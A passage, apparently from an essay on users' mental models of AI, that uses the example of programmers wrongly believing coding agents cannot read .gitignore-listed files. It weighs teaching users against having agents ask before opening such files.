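Agents also make some false beliefs more harmful. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction: Methods and Challenges*, the proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues for a 2027 workshop, gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. Git, a program that records a project's history and helps programmers share it, leaves the listed files out of that record, so people often use the list for files that contain passwords and other secrets.

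The list tells Git which files to ignore, but it does not lock them. An agent with access to the folder may read a listed file and send its contents to the company that runs the model. The programmer's belief that the agent would also follow the list is understandable, since Git does and both programs work in the same folder.

Norman's calculator users also mixed up similar devices, but they only wasted a few key presses. Here the confusion could expose a password, and the programmer might never find out, because the agent would keep writing good code. Ordinary use gives no feedback on this part of the mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not say how many programmers hold the belief.

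Ordinary chatbot users face a milder version of the problem as their chatbots take on more functions. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) describes four mental models found in interviews with 21 people about how systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work. The differences matter because people decide what to tell a chatbot based on where they think the information goes.

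It might help to ask users what they would like to know about an agent. Brachman, Kunde and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of an agentic chatbot with 24 people from a large international technology company, which the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) describes. But someone who confidently holds a false belief, such as the programmer who trusts .gitignore, won't think to ask about it, just as the pilot did not know what he didn't know about his flight management system.

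Teaching would probably work in this case. The fact to learn is short, it concerns what the agent does rather than how a neural network produces text, and the programmer can act on it by keeping secrets out of the folder or denying the agent access to them. The lesson that Rismani and colleagues' participants received had none of these advantages.

Developers could also make the belief true by having their agents refuse to open any file on the list unless the user allows it. Programmers who had never thought about the question would then be safe, as the owner of Norman's second refrigerator was. But an agent sometimes needs a listed file to do its job, and it would have to stop and ask. Most other beliefs about AI are also harder to make true this way. For example, developers have no comparable rule that would make a language model as good at arithmetic as its performance in physics would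 lead people to expect.
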